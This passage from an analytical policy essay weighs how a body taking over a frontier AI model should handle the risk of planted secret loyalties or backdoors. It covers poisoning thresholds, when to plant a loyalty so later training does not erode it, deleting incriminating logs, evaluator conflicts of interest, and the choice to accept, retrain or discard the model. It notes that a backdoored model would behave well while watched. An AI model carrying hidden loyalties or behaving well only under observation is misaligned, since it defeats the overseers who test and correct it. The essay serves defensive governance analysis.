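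Testing is easier for a receiving body than for nuclear inspectors, because the receiving body owns the system and can run whatever tests it likes in private. In nuclear inspections, the host's need for secrecy severely limits what inspectors may see, and MacArthur and colleagues find it hard to imagine how monitors could put a test source into the detector without the host knowing which one.

### How much defence is warranted

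Banerjee and Aarne want defences at four layers: the infrastructure, the training data, the finished model and the model's use. They consider all four underdeveloped and none sufficient alone. In their example, a data filter that removes 99.9% of poisoned text makes an attack harder but not impractical. If 250 documents are enough to plant a backdoor, an outsider facing this filter needs to write 1,000 times as much, or about 287 million tokens. That is only 0.00029% of a training set of 100 trillion tokens.

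They acknowledge that many of these measures slow down work, and they propose matching protection to the attacker. Their lowest level is meant to stop about ten professionals with up to $1 million, and their highest is meant to stop a state that assigns 1,000 people over several years and spends nearly $1 billion. An outgoing controller doesn't fit on this scale because it never had to break in. One of its engineers might have done, with little money, what a foreign state would have to spend heavily to do.

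Banerjee's essay *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* is more hopeful. It argues that planted loyalties are easier to defend against than *misalignment*, meaning harmful aims that a model acquires by accident. One reason is that there are few suspects. Another is that different laboratories' models are unlikely to share the same planted loyalty, so they can check one another's work, whereas accidental misalignment might affect them all. Banerjee also expects attackers to use AIs that do research to plant a loyalty, so a person must at some point instruct those AIs, and defenders could look for the instructions. Once defenders catch the culprit, they can retrain with more confidence because the cause is gone.

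These arguments are weaker after a transfer. Checking one supplier's model against another's still works, but Banerjee thinks one company will probably pull ahead of the rest, and a government would most want to take over that company's laboratory. Any incriminating messages are in logs that the outgoing controller kept and could have deleted. Banerjee also notes that a loyalty is easiest to plant at the end of training, when no later training can erode it, and that attackers usually can't rely on this because laboratories keep updating their models. But an outgoing controller that has agreed a handover date knows when its own training will end.

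Banerjee claims only that the problem is easier than misalignment, and doubts that laboratories are taking the necessary precautions. Banerjee also aims to make detection likely enough, and the consequences bad enough, that few people would try, which is a more modest goal than certainty. A receiving body could pursue this by making the outgoing controller's leaders personally liable for undisclosed access, but that would do little to deter a foreign state that had placed an agent on the staff.

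The right amount of effort also depends on what the model can do. *Secretly loyal AIs threat vectors and mitigation strategies* argued that a secret loyalty in Claude 4 Opus would have given its principal nothing valuable, because the model wasn't intelligent enough to use it. Claude 4 Opus dates from 2025, and a frontier model handed over today would be far more capable. The argument also doesn't cover a simple backdoor that runs one fixed command.

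The evaluator may also want a disloyal model. Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman, writing for the Foundation for American Innovation, point out that every US institution now positioned to evaluate frontier models belongs to the executive branch. These institutions have good reason to look for loyalty to a company or a foreign state, but little reason to look for loyalty to the executive. The executive also has power over the laboratories through contracts, export licences and antitrust cases, so a company might bias its model in the executive's favour without being asked. Dillingham and colleagues want Congress to set up an independent technical team that would test models and report to Congress and, where possible, the public.

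A transfer makes this conflict of interest worse, because the receiving body controls the training as well as the tests. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* describes leaders of AI projects as the people most likely to plant secret loyalties, and after a transfer those leaders work for the receiving body. The receiving body might also find the old controller's backdoor and keep it for its own use. An outside evaluator would provide some protection against both risks if it received the measured catch rates and raw results as well as the conclusions. But each additional evaluator could also leak the weights, and a rival state on an international body might be tempted to do so.

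### Accepting, rebuilding or discarding

Once the first four steps are complete, the body has three main choices for the model.

| Choice | What it gains | Main risk | Cost of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the model with limits | A frontier model in use soon after testing | A backdoor that the tests missed | The time that steps 1 to 4 and the tests take |
| Accept it with limits and train a replacement in parallel | The same, and eventually a model it has more reason to trust | The old model influences the new one, or staff come to rely on it | Little at first, but training takes machines away from other work |
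| Discard the model | Freedom from anything hidden in those weights | A replacement that is weaker, or comes from a supplier no more trustworthy | No model until the replacement is ready |

Useful limits include denying the model administrative permissions, keeping it out of its successor's training, and having another supplier's model repeat its most important work. The body can also monitor the model during use, which may catch some of what the earlier tests missed.

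A rough calculation suggests that the limits on the model matter more than the choice of test. Suppose that training a replacement costs $2 billion, a little below the top of the range estimated earlier, and would certainly remove the backdoor. At a suspicion of 6.25%, the replacement is worth its cost on average only if the backdoor would do more than $32 billion of harm. The weaker test leaves suspicion at 8.4%, which lowers that threshold modestly, to about $24 billion. If strict limits reduced the possible harm by 90%, then at 6.25% the replacement would be worth its cost only if the backdoor would do more than $320 billion of harm in an unrestricted model. But averages are a poor guide to harm that nobody could reverse, such as a coup. A body that fears such harm should refuse the model certain jobs even when the calculation favours accepting it.

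The calculation should also include the cost of delay. If waiting for the replacement cost another $2 billion in lost work, the $32 billion would become $64 billion. The delay could be long. Harack and colleagues estimate that a crash programme to make a few important data centres verifiable between states would take about a year, and a more robust system one to three years. That task is different, but it requires much of the same work on trusted machines and code. Retraining on the boards in the hypothetical transfer could take two more years. Meanwhile, rivals would release better models and experienced staff would leave.

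Discarding the model would also leave the outgoing controller as the only party able to use it, if that controller had secretly kept a copy.

For most transfers, the second choice looks best if the body can afford it. People can use the old model for work where a backdoor could do little harm, and compare the new model with it. But the temporary arrangement could become permanent, because each month of good behaviour makes the cost of a replacement harder to justify, even though a model with a well-designed backdoor would behave well during those months too. Before accepting the model, the body should therefore set a date for retiring the old weights and decide who can postpone it.
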